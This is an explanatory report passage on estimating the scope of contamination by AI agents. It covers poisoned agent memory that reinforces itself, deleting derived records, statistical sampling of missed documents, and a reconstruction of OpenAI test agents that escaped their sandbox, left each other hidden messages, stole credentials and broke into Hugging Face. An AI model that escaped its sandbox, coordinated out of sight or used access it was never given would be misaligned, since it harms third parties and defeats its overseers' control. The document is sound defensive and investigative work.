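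The company can test whether the bad summary influenced the recommendation by giving the reviewing agent the same documents without the summary and seeing whether it still recommends early payment. But an agent's results vary by chance far more than those of a nightly database job. Sequeira and Iqbal evaluated their system on recorded runs for this reason, and Cai and colleagues ran every scenario five times and took a majority vote.

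Suppose the agent recommends early payment in 60% of runs, whether or not it has read the bad summary. A single rerun without the summary will then drop the recommendation 40% of the time, and the summary will appear to have caused it even though it had no effect. A single rerun can just as easily miss a real effect. If the summary raised the rate from 40% to 80%, a rerun without it would still produce the recommendation 40% of the time.

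The company therefore has to compare rates, with one set of runs that includes the summary and another that does not. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

| Recommends with the summary | Recommends without it | Runs needed of each kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 40% | 23 |
| 80% | 60% | 82 |

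Testing for a distinctive value takes fewer runs because the value can't appear by chance. If the false account number turns up in even one run without the summary, another document must contain it. If it doesn't turn up, the company still needs several runs before it can rule out another source. For example, if another source would put the number into 30% of reviews, the chance of every run missing it is about 6% with eight runs (0.7⁸) and about 4% with nine.

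Runs also have to be independent. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that experiments with the same random starting point behaved so similarly that 45 of them carried about as much information as 12 independent ones. If the reviewing agent finds its documents by searching, repeating the run with one fixed set of results shows only what happens with that set.

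Removing suspect documents one at a time can miss the cause when several contain the same information. If both the bad summary and a ticket mention the changed payment details, removing either one leaves the review unchanged. The company should first remove all the suspect documents together and, if that changes the result, put them back one at a time. Cai and colleagues replace a suspect source with a neutral placeholder, such as a note that the search found nothing relevant, so that the rest of the context keeps its structure. NeuroTaint then asks a model to predict what the agent would have done, rather than repeating the whole task. This uses an average of only 457 tokens (word fragments), but the prediction isn't tested by running the agent.

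Besides the saved inputs, a full rerun needs the same version of the model. The model's tools should be disabled during the rerun, because otherwise the company may pay the attacker 23 more times. For a two-page review, a full rerun is often not worth the effort. The company can generate a new review from clean sources, have someone check it, and withdraw the old one without determining whether it was contaminated. It still has to tell the people who read the old review that it was withdrawn.

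### When an agent reads back what it wrote

Memory and retrieval stores let a single bad item reinforce itself. The agent reads a false note, writes an answer based on it, and saves the answer as another note. The next search may return both notes, which appear to confirm each other.

Chen and colleagues gave a model a store of ten records about one invented fact, such as a company's revenue. Nine of the records had one digit wrong. At each step, the model saw eight randomly chosen records and answered a question, and the software added the model's answer to the store without deleting anything. After 150 steps, false records were the majority in 173 of 220 runs, and in most of those runs almost all the records were false. In another 39 runs, false records had fallen to less than a third of the store. Only eight runs ended in between, so the average describes almost none of the runs, and a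 company can't assume that its own store will end up moderately contaminated.

Larger models were no safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in all 20 of its runs. Models copied false records less often when they had learned the real answer in training. They repeated a unanimous falsehood 41% of the time for facts they had learned relatively well, compared with 71% for less familiar ones. No model learns a supplier's bank account in training, so the purchasing company should expect rates near the upper end of that range.

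Chen and colleagues also tried several remedies. In a first set of 15 runs per schedule, they inserted a fixed number of verified records at different times:

| When the verified records went in | Runs that ended mostly false |
| --- | --- |
| At the start | 20% |
| Evenly throughout | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

The order stayed the same in a larger set. Correcting a store on day 31 should therefore do more good than making the same corrections a month later. A filter that admitted new records only if they agreed with the majority made things much worse, leaving stores 99.3% false for every model. Once most records are false, the filter rejects corrections. If nine notes in the company's store give the same account number, staff should check how many independent sources they have, since all nine may come from one email. Labeling the records the model had written itself did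 not help either, unless the labels also happened to separate true records from false ones.

These results come from a store that only grows and a search that picks records at random. When Chen and colleagues ranked records by similarity instead, as real stores usually do, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell by 50 percentage points for stores that began 10% false but rose slightly for stores that began 90% false. The exact percentages therefore won't apply to a company's store, but the warning about majority agreement probably will.

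Stored content also had lasting effects in other tests. *AgentCanary* (2026) planted malicious content in agents' memories and found that it affected how most of the models tested handled later, harmless requests. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that summarising a hostile conversation can remove the openly toxic wording while the framing continues to affect what the agent writes. A safety filter may then pass the summary, so a company that asks an agent to condense its memory during an investigation may make the contamination harder to find. The remedy that worked best was to clean the content before the agent summarised it.

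### Why deleting the original is not enough

If the company finds and deletes the false note in the purchasing agent's memory, anything the agent has already written from it stays unchanged. That may include a summary of the week, a fact about the supplier and an entry in the supplier's profile, each a separate record with its own text.

In Ameur and colleagues' largest test, the model had copied the exact secret from 60 of 71 planted messages into at least one other memory. Deleting the messages left all those copies readable. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, also finds that forgetting in published designs usually edits one version of a record and leaves the versions made from it. Some designs only lower a record's priority, so the right question can still retrieve it.

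To make a record searchable, the software saves another copy of its text in a separate index, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Many indexes only hide a deleted entry and leave its numbers in the file, and someone can often reconstruct much of the text from them. Deleted text may also survive in unused parts of the database file and in backups. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a widely used memory tool, writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. All of these copies matter for a privacy request, but for contamination the urgent ones are those that an agent can still retrieve. Restoring last week's backup could make the others retrievable again. The history table may help the investigation because it shows what the agent had stored.

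Telling the agent to forget the supplier's account number is even less reliable. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) points out that a memory system able to remove only the notes its search retrieves will leave the rest.

The company should instead use the broad rule to list everything derived from the bad note, and take it all out of use. This removes good material too, because deleting one message may mean deleting a whole summary that drew on many others (*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, 2026). But the agent can rewrite the summary from the sources that remain. In Ameur and colleagues' test, removing everything derived from 1% of the messages cut the agent's score on a set of questions from 27.8 to 13.8, and rewriting the lost memories brought it back to 27.9. The rewriting took one call to the model for each affected conversation. When software can rebuild a memory this easily,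 it makes little sense to spend hours deciding which summaries are actually bad.

### When a narrower test is safe enough

The choice depends on what an item can do next and on whether anyone can check it against an independent source:

| Item | What to do | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment order | Hold it and confirm the account with the supplier | The answer settles the matter whatever the agent read |
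| Memory note, setting or standing instruction | Apply the broad rule, then rebuild | One missed item can restart the problem |
| Message to an agent that can act | Apply the broad rule until someone has inspected that agent's memory | A changed decision may leave no trace in the text |
| Review or report for staff | Match claims first, and have a person read the flagged items | A reader can still correct a mistake |
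| Anything without a record of its context | Treat it as tainted | The narrower tests need to know the sources |

The kind of bad content matters as much as the type of item. If it is a false account number, searching for the number and the claims around it will find most of the damage. If the original email also contained instructions, such as to favour one supplier or copy a paragraph into other documents, the agent may have followed them without repeating their wording. The company should then use the broad rule for everything except items that someone can verify directly, at least until it has read the instructions and knows what to look for.

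The broad rule is also practical more often than people may expect. If the two other agents start each task with a fresh context and read only a few documents, the rule may mark 4% of their work, and staff can check everything it marks. If it marks 87%, the company can still use it to decide what to hold back from payments and memory, and use the narrower tests to decide which of the remaining items to read first. Items that pass only a narrow test should stay on the list as unverified.

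## Estimating what the trace missed and deciding where to stop

The purchasing company's trace has spread well beyond the agent's own 720 items, because people and programs kept making new documents from them. Staff have confirmed 90 contaminated documents by tracing lineage, and 60 by searching for the false account number and the claims around it. They found 45 of these documents both ways, so the total is 105. Another 20,000 documents in the company's shared folders have no known link to the agent. The company now has to estimate how many contaminated documents it has missed and decide whether finding them is worth the work.

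### Why a list of found items is not an estimate

During the 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak, officials identified 172 infected farms in Devon, England. *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* (Handel, Bronsvoort and colleagues, 2011) reports that once the animals on the last of these farms were dead, officials tested sheep on about 4,400 farms and found ten more that had been infected without anyone noticing. The farms identified during the outbreak were more likely than those ten to keep cattle and to be close to another infected farm, so the search had apparently worked best where people expected the disease.

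More checking inside the boundary would not have revealed those ten farms. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any search that divides a collection into items to review and items to leave out. Reviewers would find the same things inside the boundary even if every item outside it were bad. The purchasing company could therefore keep rereading its 105 documents without learning anything about the other 20,000.

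NIST gives similar advice for computer intrusions. In its 2025 recommendations, it tells responders to check other potential targets for signs of compromise, as well as the known ones. Otherwise, they may underestimate the incident, and it may continue elsewhere indefinitely.

### Estimating the total from two searches

The overlap between two searches gives a first estimate of what both missed. The text search found 45 of the 90 documents that the lineage trace found, plus 15 that the trace missed. If the text search also found half of all the documents that the trace missed, another 15 are still undiscovered, for a total of 120.

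Ecologists developed this method, *capture-recapture*, to count wild animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry a mark. If the first search finds *n*₁ items, the second finds *n*₂ and *m* are in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 90 × 60 ÷ 45 = 120

*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also gives a version with less bias in small samples, and a formula for its variance. For the purchasing company, this version again gives about 120, with a 95% range of roughly 108 to 132.

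The method rests on four assumptions, which *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* sets out for patient records. Each has an equivalent for documents:

| Assumption | For the purchasing company | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The population is closed | Nobody creates or deletes contaminated copies between the two searches | The two searches cover different sets of documents |
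| Matches are reliable | Staff recognise the same document under two file names | Missing five of the 45 matches raises the estimate to 135 |
| The two searches are independent | Neither team uses the other's results | The estimate is usually too low |
| Every item is equally easy to find | A reworded recommendation is as easy to find as a copied number | The estimate is too low if the same items are hard for both searches |

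The last two are the hardest to meet. Neither search would find a private spreadsheet in which a buyer retyped the bad recommendation without the account number. If 80 such documents exist, the company still counts 90, 60 and 45 and estimates 120, but the real total is 200. The range of 108 to 132 doesn't account for this error, because it allows only for chance and assumes the method is right.

The company can at least see how much the answer depends on the assumption. This table varies the share of documents missed by the trace that the text search manages to find:

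| Share found by the text search | Missed by both | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 5 | 110 |
| 50%, as for documents the trace found | 15 | 120 |
| 25% | 45 | 150 |
| 10% | 135 | 240 |

The first row could be right if the methods complement each other, for example if the search picks up copies in emails that no lineage tool covers. The three counts cannot show which row is right. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) ran a similar test on two lists and found that a small dependence between them hardly changed the estimate, but a stronger one changed it noticeably.

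### What went wrong in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have run into the same difficulty when using capture-recapture to count people missing from official records. Cancer registries, for example, often compare death certificates with hospital discharge records. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) points out that both are more likely to include severe cases, so mild cases can be missing from both.

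One source may also pass cases to the other. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured", because their appearance on the second list provides no information about the size of the population. Suppose the search team found ten of the 45 shared documents only because the lineage team told it about them. Without those ten, the estimate is 90 × 50 ÷ 35, or about 129. The two teams should therefore work separately until both have finished their lists.

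A third list can help detect dependence between lists, but estimates can still vary widely with the choice of model. The same study analyzed 192,551 drug users in England who appeared on lists of people in treatment, arrested or on probation. Four statistical models fitted the overlaps perfectly, yet their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rules for choosing a model would have led to the highest figure, which experts considered infeasible.

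*Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* (Jones, Welton and colleagues, 2015), a later study of people who inject drugs in Bristol, found that equally good models gave estimates of their number from 2,740 to 6,890. With a narrower treatment list, the best-fitting simple model gave 2,350, fewer than the 2,450 people already counted. Adding housing status and data on drug-related deaths gave a final estimate of 2,770. The purchasing company can also get outside data by asking the real supplier how much money is missing.

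Capture-recapture is therefore most useful as a warning. If the two searches had only five documents in common, the company would know that both were missing a lot. A large overlap is weaker evidence, because the searches may be good at finding the same kinds of documents.

### Sampling outside the boundary

If one of the two searches is a random sample, the searches are independent, because random selection isn't affected by what makes a document hard to find. Doerfler and colleagues call such a sample an "anchor stream" and apply the method to cancer recurrences, where hospital reports formed one list and a check of 200 randomly chosen patients formed the other.

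To do the same, the purchasing company numbers its 20,000 remaining documents, has a computer pick 300 at random and has staff read them all. Suppose they find no contamination. If 1% of the documents were contaminated, a sample of 300 would be clean only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the documents, or about 200, are contaminated.

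This calculation has a shortcut, the *rule of three*: if a random sample of *n* items contains no bad ones, the 95% upper limit on the proportion of bad items is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. Likewise, the 200 here is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero.

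A limit of 1% sounds reassuring, but 200 missed documents would be almost twice as many as the 105 the company has found. Its two searches could have found as little as a third of the contamination. To lower the limit to 20 documents, the rule of three requires a sample of about 3,000. The exact number is slightly smaller because staff never draw the same document twice. According to Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a clean sample rules out *m* or more bad items among *N*, with a 5% risk of error, if it contains at least

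*N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*m*))

items. With *N* = 20,000 and *m* = 20, that is about 2,780. At 15 minutes each, reading them takes almost 700 hours, compared with 75 hours for the first 300.

A method can avoid most of this work only by making assumptions about where the contamination is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that any valid method must read a number of outside items proportional to *N*/*m*. Here, a method that always gives the all-clear when nothing is wrong must read at least 950 documents on average.

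These figures assume that reviewers recognise every contaminated document they read. If they catch only half, a clean sample of 300 is equivalent to a perfectly checked sample of 150, and the limit doubles to 2%, or about 400 documents. The company can measure the catch rate by mixing known contaminated documents into the sample without telling the reviewers. Twenty would be too few for a precise estimate, because if reviewers caught ten of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

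The sample also has to be spread across many folders. Documents in the same folder tend to resemble each other, so ten from one folder provide less information than ten from ten different folders. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes the correction for animals from the same herd, which divides the sample size by 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*, where *b* is the number taken from each group and *ρ* measures how alike its members are. If the company took ten documents from each of 30 folders and *ρ* was 0.1, its 300 documents would count as only 158, and the limit would be 1.9%.

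If one of the 300 is contaminated, the best estimate for the whole 20,000 is 67, and the upper limit rises to about 315. Staff should find out why both searches missed the document and then search for others like it. They need a fresh sample to show that the improved search works, because they designed it around what they found in the first 300.

### Why random samples need targeted ones

A random sample is a good way to put an upper bound on how many contaminated documents remain, but it will often miss them when they are rare. If 15 remain among the 20,000, a sample of 300 has only about a 20% chance of including at least one. Searching the places where contamination is likely can be much better at finding them.

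Handel and colleagues compared risk-based and random testing using the Devon outbreak. They used a model of how the disease spread to rank sheep farms by their risk of undiscovered infection. If infection remained, testing the 184 highest-ranked farms gave a 95% chance of detecting it, whereas random selection needed 945 farms for the same chance. Even if officials tested the same farms either way, at 50 a day, starting with the riskiest would have found an infected one about 16 days sooner.

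The gain depends on ranking the risks correctly. The purchasing company could start with spreadsheets that the 35 recipients edited after day 18, files that the two other agents load automatically, and folders with missing logs. If it is wrong about how the contamination spread, all of these may be clean while the damage is somewhere else. It should divide its time between a random sample and the likely places, and keep the results separate because the rule of three does not apply to documents that staff picked because they looked suspicious.

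### Three classes of item

The company needs something to do with each item while the estimates are still uncertain. It can sort everything into three classes:

| Class | In the example | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed contaminated | 105 documents | Withdraw or correct it, tell everyone who used it, and trace forward from it |
| Exposed but untested | 400 documents | Hold it if it can trigger a payment or steer an agent; otherwise mark it as unverified and review it in order of likely harm |
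| Not known to be exposed | 20,000 documents | Leave it in use, and check random and targeted samples |

An exposed item that has only passed a text search stays in the second class. Calling the third class "clean" would be a mistake, because it can include items that had contact with the agent but whose log entries are missing.

### When an item is worth reviewing

For the 400 exposed documents, the company can compare the cost of a review with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a review costs $20 and a contaminated document left in use causes $2,000 of damage on average. If *p* is the chance that a document is contaminated, leaving it alone costs *p* × $2,000 on average. Reviewing it is worthwhile when

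*p* × $2,000 > $20, or *p* > 1%

Reviewing all 400 exposed documents costs $8,000. If earlier checks suggest that about 3% of them are contaminated, the review prevents about $24,000 of damage, so the company should do it. Suppose staff find 12 contaminated documents this way, which brings the confirmed total to 117.

The threshold depends on how reliably reviewers catch contamination and on what the alternatives to review cost. If reviewers catch only half of the contaminated documents, reviewing a contaminated document prevents only $1,000 of damage on average, and the threshold is 2%. If software can rebuild a summary from clean sources for $1, rebuilding is worthwhile when the chance of contamination is above 0.05%, and nobody needs to read the old version.

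The same comparison shows how large the random sample should be. If the company reads 300 documents and finds them all clean, reading the remaining 19,700 would cost $394,000. Even if 1% of those were contaminated, reading them would prevent only about that much damage, so the company has little financial reason to continue. If only 15 were contaminated, it would spend more than $26,000 to find each one. But if each contaminated document could cause $20,000 of damage, the threshold would be 0.1%, and the company would need to find about 3,000 documents clean before it could stop on this basis.

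*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to people who read search results to make a decision. It recommends that they continue only while the expected improvement to the decision justifies the cost of reading another document. Under most existing rules, reviewers continue until they have found a fixed share of the relevant documents. A patent examiner using the paper's approach can stop after finding one earlier document that rules out the patent. In tests on patent searches and medical reviews, the paper's rules generally gave better results than fixed targets, under the costs it assumed. Similarly, if the purchasing company would rebuild its retrieval store after finding a single false entry, staff can stop reading the store as soon as they find one.

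The threshold works poorly when the harm is irreversible or hard to express in money, so the company should confirm every pending payment, however unlikely contamination seems. If an agent had written drug doses or settings for a machine that could injure someone, the agent's operator should check or withdraw every exposed item.

Averages can also mislead. If 99 documents are harmless and one would cost $200,000, the average harm is $2,000, but the company shouldn't treat all 100 alike. It should first group items by what they can do, for example by putting memory notes that could restart the compromise in their own group. The calculation also has to include any losses that fall on suppliers or customers, although a company that pays for the reviews may be tempted to leave them out.

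### When to stop and when to reopen

NIST recommends declaring the end of recovery on the basis of set criteria. For the purchasing company, a reasonable rule is to stop when all of these are true:

1. Staff have followed every confirmed item forward until their checks found no more contamination.
2. No untested item can trigger a payment, steer an agent or restart the compromise.
3. Staff have reviewed, rebuilt or withdrawn every other exposed item above the review threshold.
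4. Targeted checks of the likeliest places outside the boundary have found nothing new.
5. A fresh random sample is clean, and its upper limit, adjusted for the reviewers' catch rate, is no higher than the review threshold.

The company should choose the sample size before anyone reads the sample. If it keeps drawing samples until one is clean, it will eventually get a clean one by luck. If 1% of the outside documents are contaminated, one sample of 300 has a 5% chance of being clean, but the chance that at least one of five such samples is clean is about 22%. A company that wants to allow five attempts can keep the overall risk at 5% by sampling 459 documents each time.

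Legal teams face the same problem when they search for documents to hand over in a lawsuit. A team commonly estimates after every batch what share of the relevant documents it has found, and stops the first time the estimate reaches the target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) examined this practice in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. In their simple example, with a target of 50% and a test sample of ten relevant documents, the team stops on average after finding only about 45%.

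After stopping, the company should reopen the trace for any of the reasons that would reopen the window. It should also do so if someone finds a contaminated document outside the boundary, recovers a missing log, or learns from a later test that reviewers were catching fewer contaminated documents than the company had assumed. One new document does not prove the upper limit was wrong, because a limit of 200 allows for some. The company's response should depend on why the searches missed the document. If a buyer mistyped the account number in one copy, a search for similar numbers may be enough. If the document came from a folder that nobody had searched, staff should trace that folder and draw a new sample.

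### Wording the result

A report on the scope of an incident should give a range and explain what it rests on. The purchasing company could write:

> We have confirmed 117 contaminated documents. We also read a random sample of 300 of the 20,000 documents with no known link to the agent, and found no contamination. At 95% confidence, at most about 200 of those 20,000 are contaminated, or 400 if our reviewers miss half of the contaminated documents they read. The total is therefore between 117 and roughly 520. We examined the mail, ticket and database logs for days 13 to 30. We have no records of what employees did with downloaded spreadsheets.

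The capture-recapture estimate of 120 can go in a separate sentence, with a warning that it assumes the two searches were independent. Giving 120 alone would make the result seem far more certain than it is.

The choice between "no evidence of" and "evidence of no" needs particular care, because readers easily take the first to mean the second:

| Wording | When it is justified |
| --- | --- |
| "We found no evidence that the contract files were affected" | Staff looked and found nothing, and the report names the files and logs they examined |
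| "We have evidence that the contract files were not affected" | Staff compared every file with copies that the agent could not have changed, and they matched |
| "We do not know whether the contract files were affected" | Nobody has looked, or the necessary records are missing |

Medical researchers have a similar problem with statements such as "no serious adverse effects were seen". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. A supplier who reads that the company found "no evidence" of further false payments should ask similar questions. If the payment log covers only days 20 to 30, the statement is true but doesn't rule out a false payment on day 19.

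## Two incidents in which the first estimate of scope changed

The purchasing company is invented, so its figures are tidy. Two real incidents better show how an estimate of scope develops while people are still collecting evidence. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In August 2025, thieves broke into other companies' systems with access tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. In both cases, the first public account needed correcting, though parts of it proved accurate.

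### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they reached the internet through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. They then took over someone else's testing program on the cloud service Modal and used it to attack Hugging Face.

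Hugging Face knew only part of this when it published its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The notice listed unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company had not finished checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and it did not know which AI model was behind the attack. It had found no tampering with public models or datasets, and had verified that its published software was clean.

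Most of this has held up, largely because Hugging Face drew no conclusions about what it had not yet checked. Hugging Face published the details on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and OpenAI published its own technical report in August.

### What the 17,600 actions count

Hugging Face had already counted more than 17,000 events for the first notice. The timeline gives about 17,600, and Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives 17,613. The number hardly changed, but Hugging Face became more careful about what it covered. On 16 July the company described its source as the "full attacker action log". The timeline limits the figure to actions "that we were able to recover", in a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

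Most of the evidence came from outside Hugging Face's own systems. While fighting off the intrusion, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the launchpad and later matched them with the company's platform logs. The reconstruction is therefore best for activity that passed through the launchpad. OpenAI also describes agents that sent requests through Artifactory and public web services, and some of those may be missing from the 17,600.

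noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day. OpenAI's report shows what the agents had achieved by then:

| Day | Actions recovered | Progress of the attack (times in UTC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July | 3,779 | Agents take over the launchpad |
| 10 July | 1,135 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face user tokens exposed in a public dataset |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Agents read secrets from a Hugging Face production program at 04:38 and run their own commands there from 16:07 |
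| 12 July | 3,892 | Agents collect more credentials and private data |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Agents download source code; the last recovered action is at 14:14 |

The table shows why some accounts say the attack lasted four and a half days and others say two and a half. The recovered actions run from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, but the agents first obtained data from inside Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July, about 2.4 days before the end. More than a quarter of the actions (4,914) took place on the first two days. Anyone who wants to know when Hugging Face's secrets were exposed needs the shorter period, but the owner of the launchpad needs the longer one.

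Even the longer period starts where it does partly because it is based on a log from the launchpad, which cannot contain anything the agents did before they found the launchpad. OpenAI's records show that agents had reached the public internet by 00:06 on 8 July, a day earlier.

The two companies' times also differ. According to noze, the timeline shows commands running on the launchpad with full administrator rights from 04:01 on 9 July. The first such access OpenAI confirmed was at 11:34. The earlier time is probably more accurate, because Hugging Face had logs from the launchpad.

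The stolen credentials were harder to count than the actions, because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the credentials that Hugging Face eventually recovered. If Hugging Face had relied on that search, it would have left the other 75% working.

### Five datasets and a deleted branch

By 27 July, Hugging Face could answer the question it had left open about customers' data. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes what appears to be the original answer, that the only customer content accessed was a set of solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym, "stored in five datasets". When Schneier quoted the same passage on 3 August, it referred to five datasets "whose names and files suggest a connection" to the tests.

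The number stayed the same, but Hugging Face no longer stated what the datasets contained. An access log can show that somebody opened a dataset, but somebody has to examine the contents to know what the intruder obtained, because names and files are only a hint. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach treats the edit as a normal correction and argues that the real failure would be to change such claims silently. That seems right, provided the five owners also hear about the change.

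OpenAI's report gives more detail about private data but no count of datasets. Agents downloaded a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. They copied a 16 MB private archive, encrypted it and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset. One agent read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI does not match these items to Hugging Face's five datasets, so an outsider cannot use its report to check that total. The public copies also created a second task, which was to find out whether anyone had downloaded them before Hugging Face took them down.

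The estimate for source code changed more. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported that its container images (ready-to-run copies of software) and published packages were clean. According to noze's summary of the timeline, the agents had obtained permission to write to the company's code repositories, but a review had found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. In August, OpenAI added that agents had downloaded four private repositories. They had also modified one repository, opened a draft pull request (a proposal to change the code) and triggered the automated tests that run on such proposals. The request was closed and its branch deleted before anything was merged or released.

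A report of an unauthorised branch and a review that found none can both be true if the review described the repositories as they stood afterwards. By then, the automated tests had already run the agents' code once. Responders should therefore search a repository's history, including deleted branches, as well as its present state.

The conclusion that no altered software reached customers is better supported. Hugging Face compared its published images and packages with their expected digests (hashes), and they matched. This is evidence that the files were unchanged, provided the agents could not edit the expected digests.

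### A week to connect the two halves

Hugging Face had traced the attack back to the launchpad, but it did not know who was using it. OpenAI had the agents and their transcripts, but it did not know that they had broken into Hugging Face. A week passed between the last recovered action and the moment when the two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident:

| Date | What happened |
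| --- | --- |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice, with the AI model unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, and staff begin stopping ExploitGym |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that its agents had used for storage, and contacts Hugging Face again |
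| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

On 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that it had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them. It added that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. According to Willison's chronology, which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked for the credentials to be revoked.

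So the connection depended on four exact strings that both companies held: two credentials, a server address and an account name. They worked much like lot codes in a food recall, although nobody had designed them for that purpose. If Hugging Face already had the server address on 17 July, the companies could have made the connection three days earlier by exchanging such identifiers that day. They could have compared hashes instead of sending each other live credentials.

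But OpenAI had no reason to offer its identifiers on 17 July, because it was asking as a possible victim. An organisation that asks a supplier "were we affected?" should also consider asking "could this have come from us?", at least if it runs agents that can write to outside systems. Hugging Face's notice had included a useful clue, the description of an agent framework apparently built for security research and working from many short-lived sandboxes.

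Hugging Face had cut off the intruder and begun replacing credentials before it knew who the intruder was. But determining the scope depended on the connection, because the figure of four downloaded repositories, the list of private files and the draft pull request's history in OpenAI's report all draw on OpenAI's records.

### How far back the problem went at OpenAI

OpenAI had earlier estimated the scope too narrowly. On 27 June, an alert led its responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other machines. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After Artifactory crashed on 4 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt server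 on 6 July. The evaluations resumed the next day.

Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server less than 47 hours after it came online. The responders had treated the incident as a compromised server and blocked the route they knew about. They had not established why the agents kept attacking the server or what else the agents could do with it. The model that later drove most of the attack had also been trained while agents had the message board and internet access through Artifactory, and rebuilding the server could not remove any habit the model had learned.

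On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's cache, and used them to make themselves new administrator credentials. OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts in the first hours of 20 July.

When OpenAI looked further back, it found that agents had written their first known stray file to Artifactory on 20 April and posted the first message there on 12 May. On 13 May, an agent used an exposed Hugging Face user token to look for a missing file. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens, wrote to a Hugging Face repository and set up a relay on the platform to reach other websites. These events came from an unrelated research workload, and OpenAI has no evidence connecting them to the July intrusion.

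Whether the events of May are in scope depends on the purpose of the investigation. They do not belong in an account of how the July attack worked, but a Hugging Face user whose token was misused on 26 May, 44 days before the first action in Hugging Face's timeline, would want to know about it. A company that defines an incident by one attack may need a second, wider time window to cover everything the same operator's agents did without permission.

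### What outside investigators added

OpenAI also invited outside investigators and limited them to activity between 26 June and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Almost all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Their figures therefore cover the attack and the days before it, but not the spring or the events of 19 July.

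The number of agents changes the estimate of scope, because the passages Schneier quotes from Hugging Face's timeline refer to "the agent" throughout. When many agents work through one launchpad and share stolen keys, their victim may well see a single intruder.

Wijk and colleagues report that a small fraction of the relevant communication and activity was missing from their data. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set on their third visit, after they had pointed out limitations in the earlier sets. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated had been altered in places.

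A second group, Swarm traces, found more evidence without access to either company. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes how the group followed links that the agents had created on a public link-shortening service and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code and data. The links had been public for over two months. Hugging Face said it had not known about this list of links, but that the material duplicated what it already had.

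Those two statements are compatible because Hugging Face knew the content but had not found all the copies, and probably could not have. Some of the copies contained Hugging Face access keys, but the company had revoked the keys in July, so finding another copy in September did no further harm. Revoking credentials makes every copy useless, which is a far better plan than trying to find them all. The purchasing company can't do the same with its false account number unless the bank closes the account.

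The list of affected outsiders also grew. Dubach notes that OpenAI updated its public account to report limited use of four accounts on outside services. The investigators at Swarm traces began their search because they learned in September that OpenAI agents had tried to use a product from the investigators' own company in June.

### Tokens stolen from a chat agent

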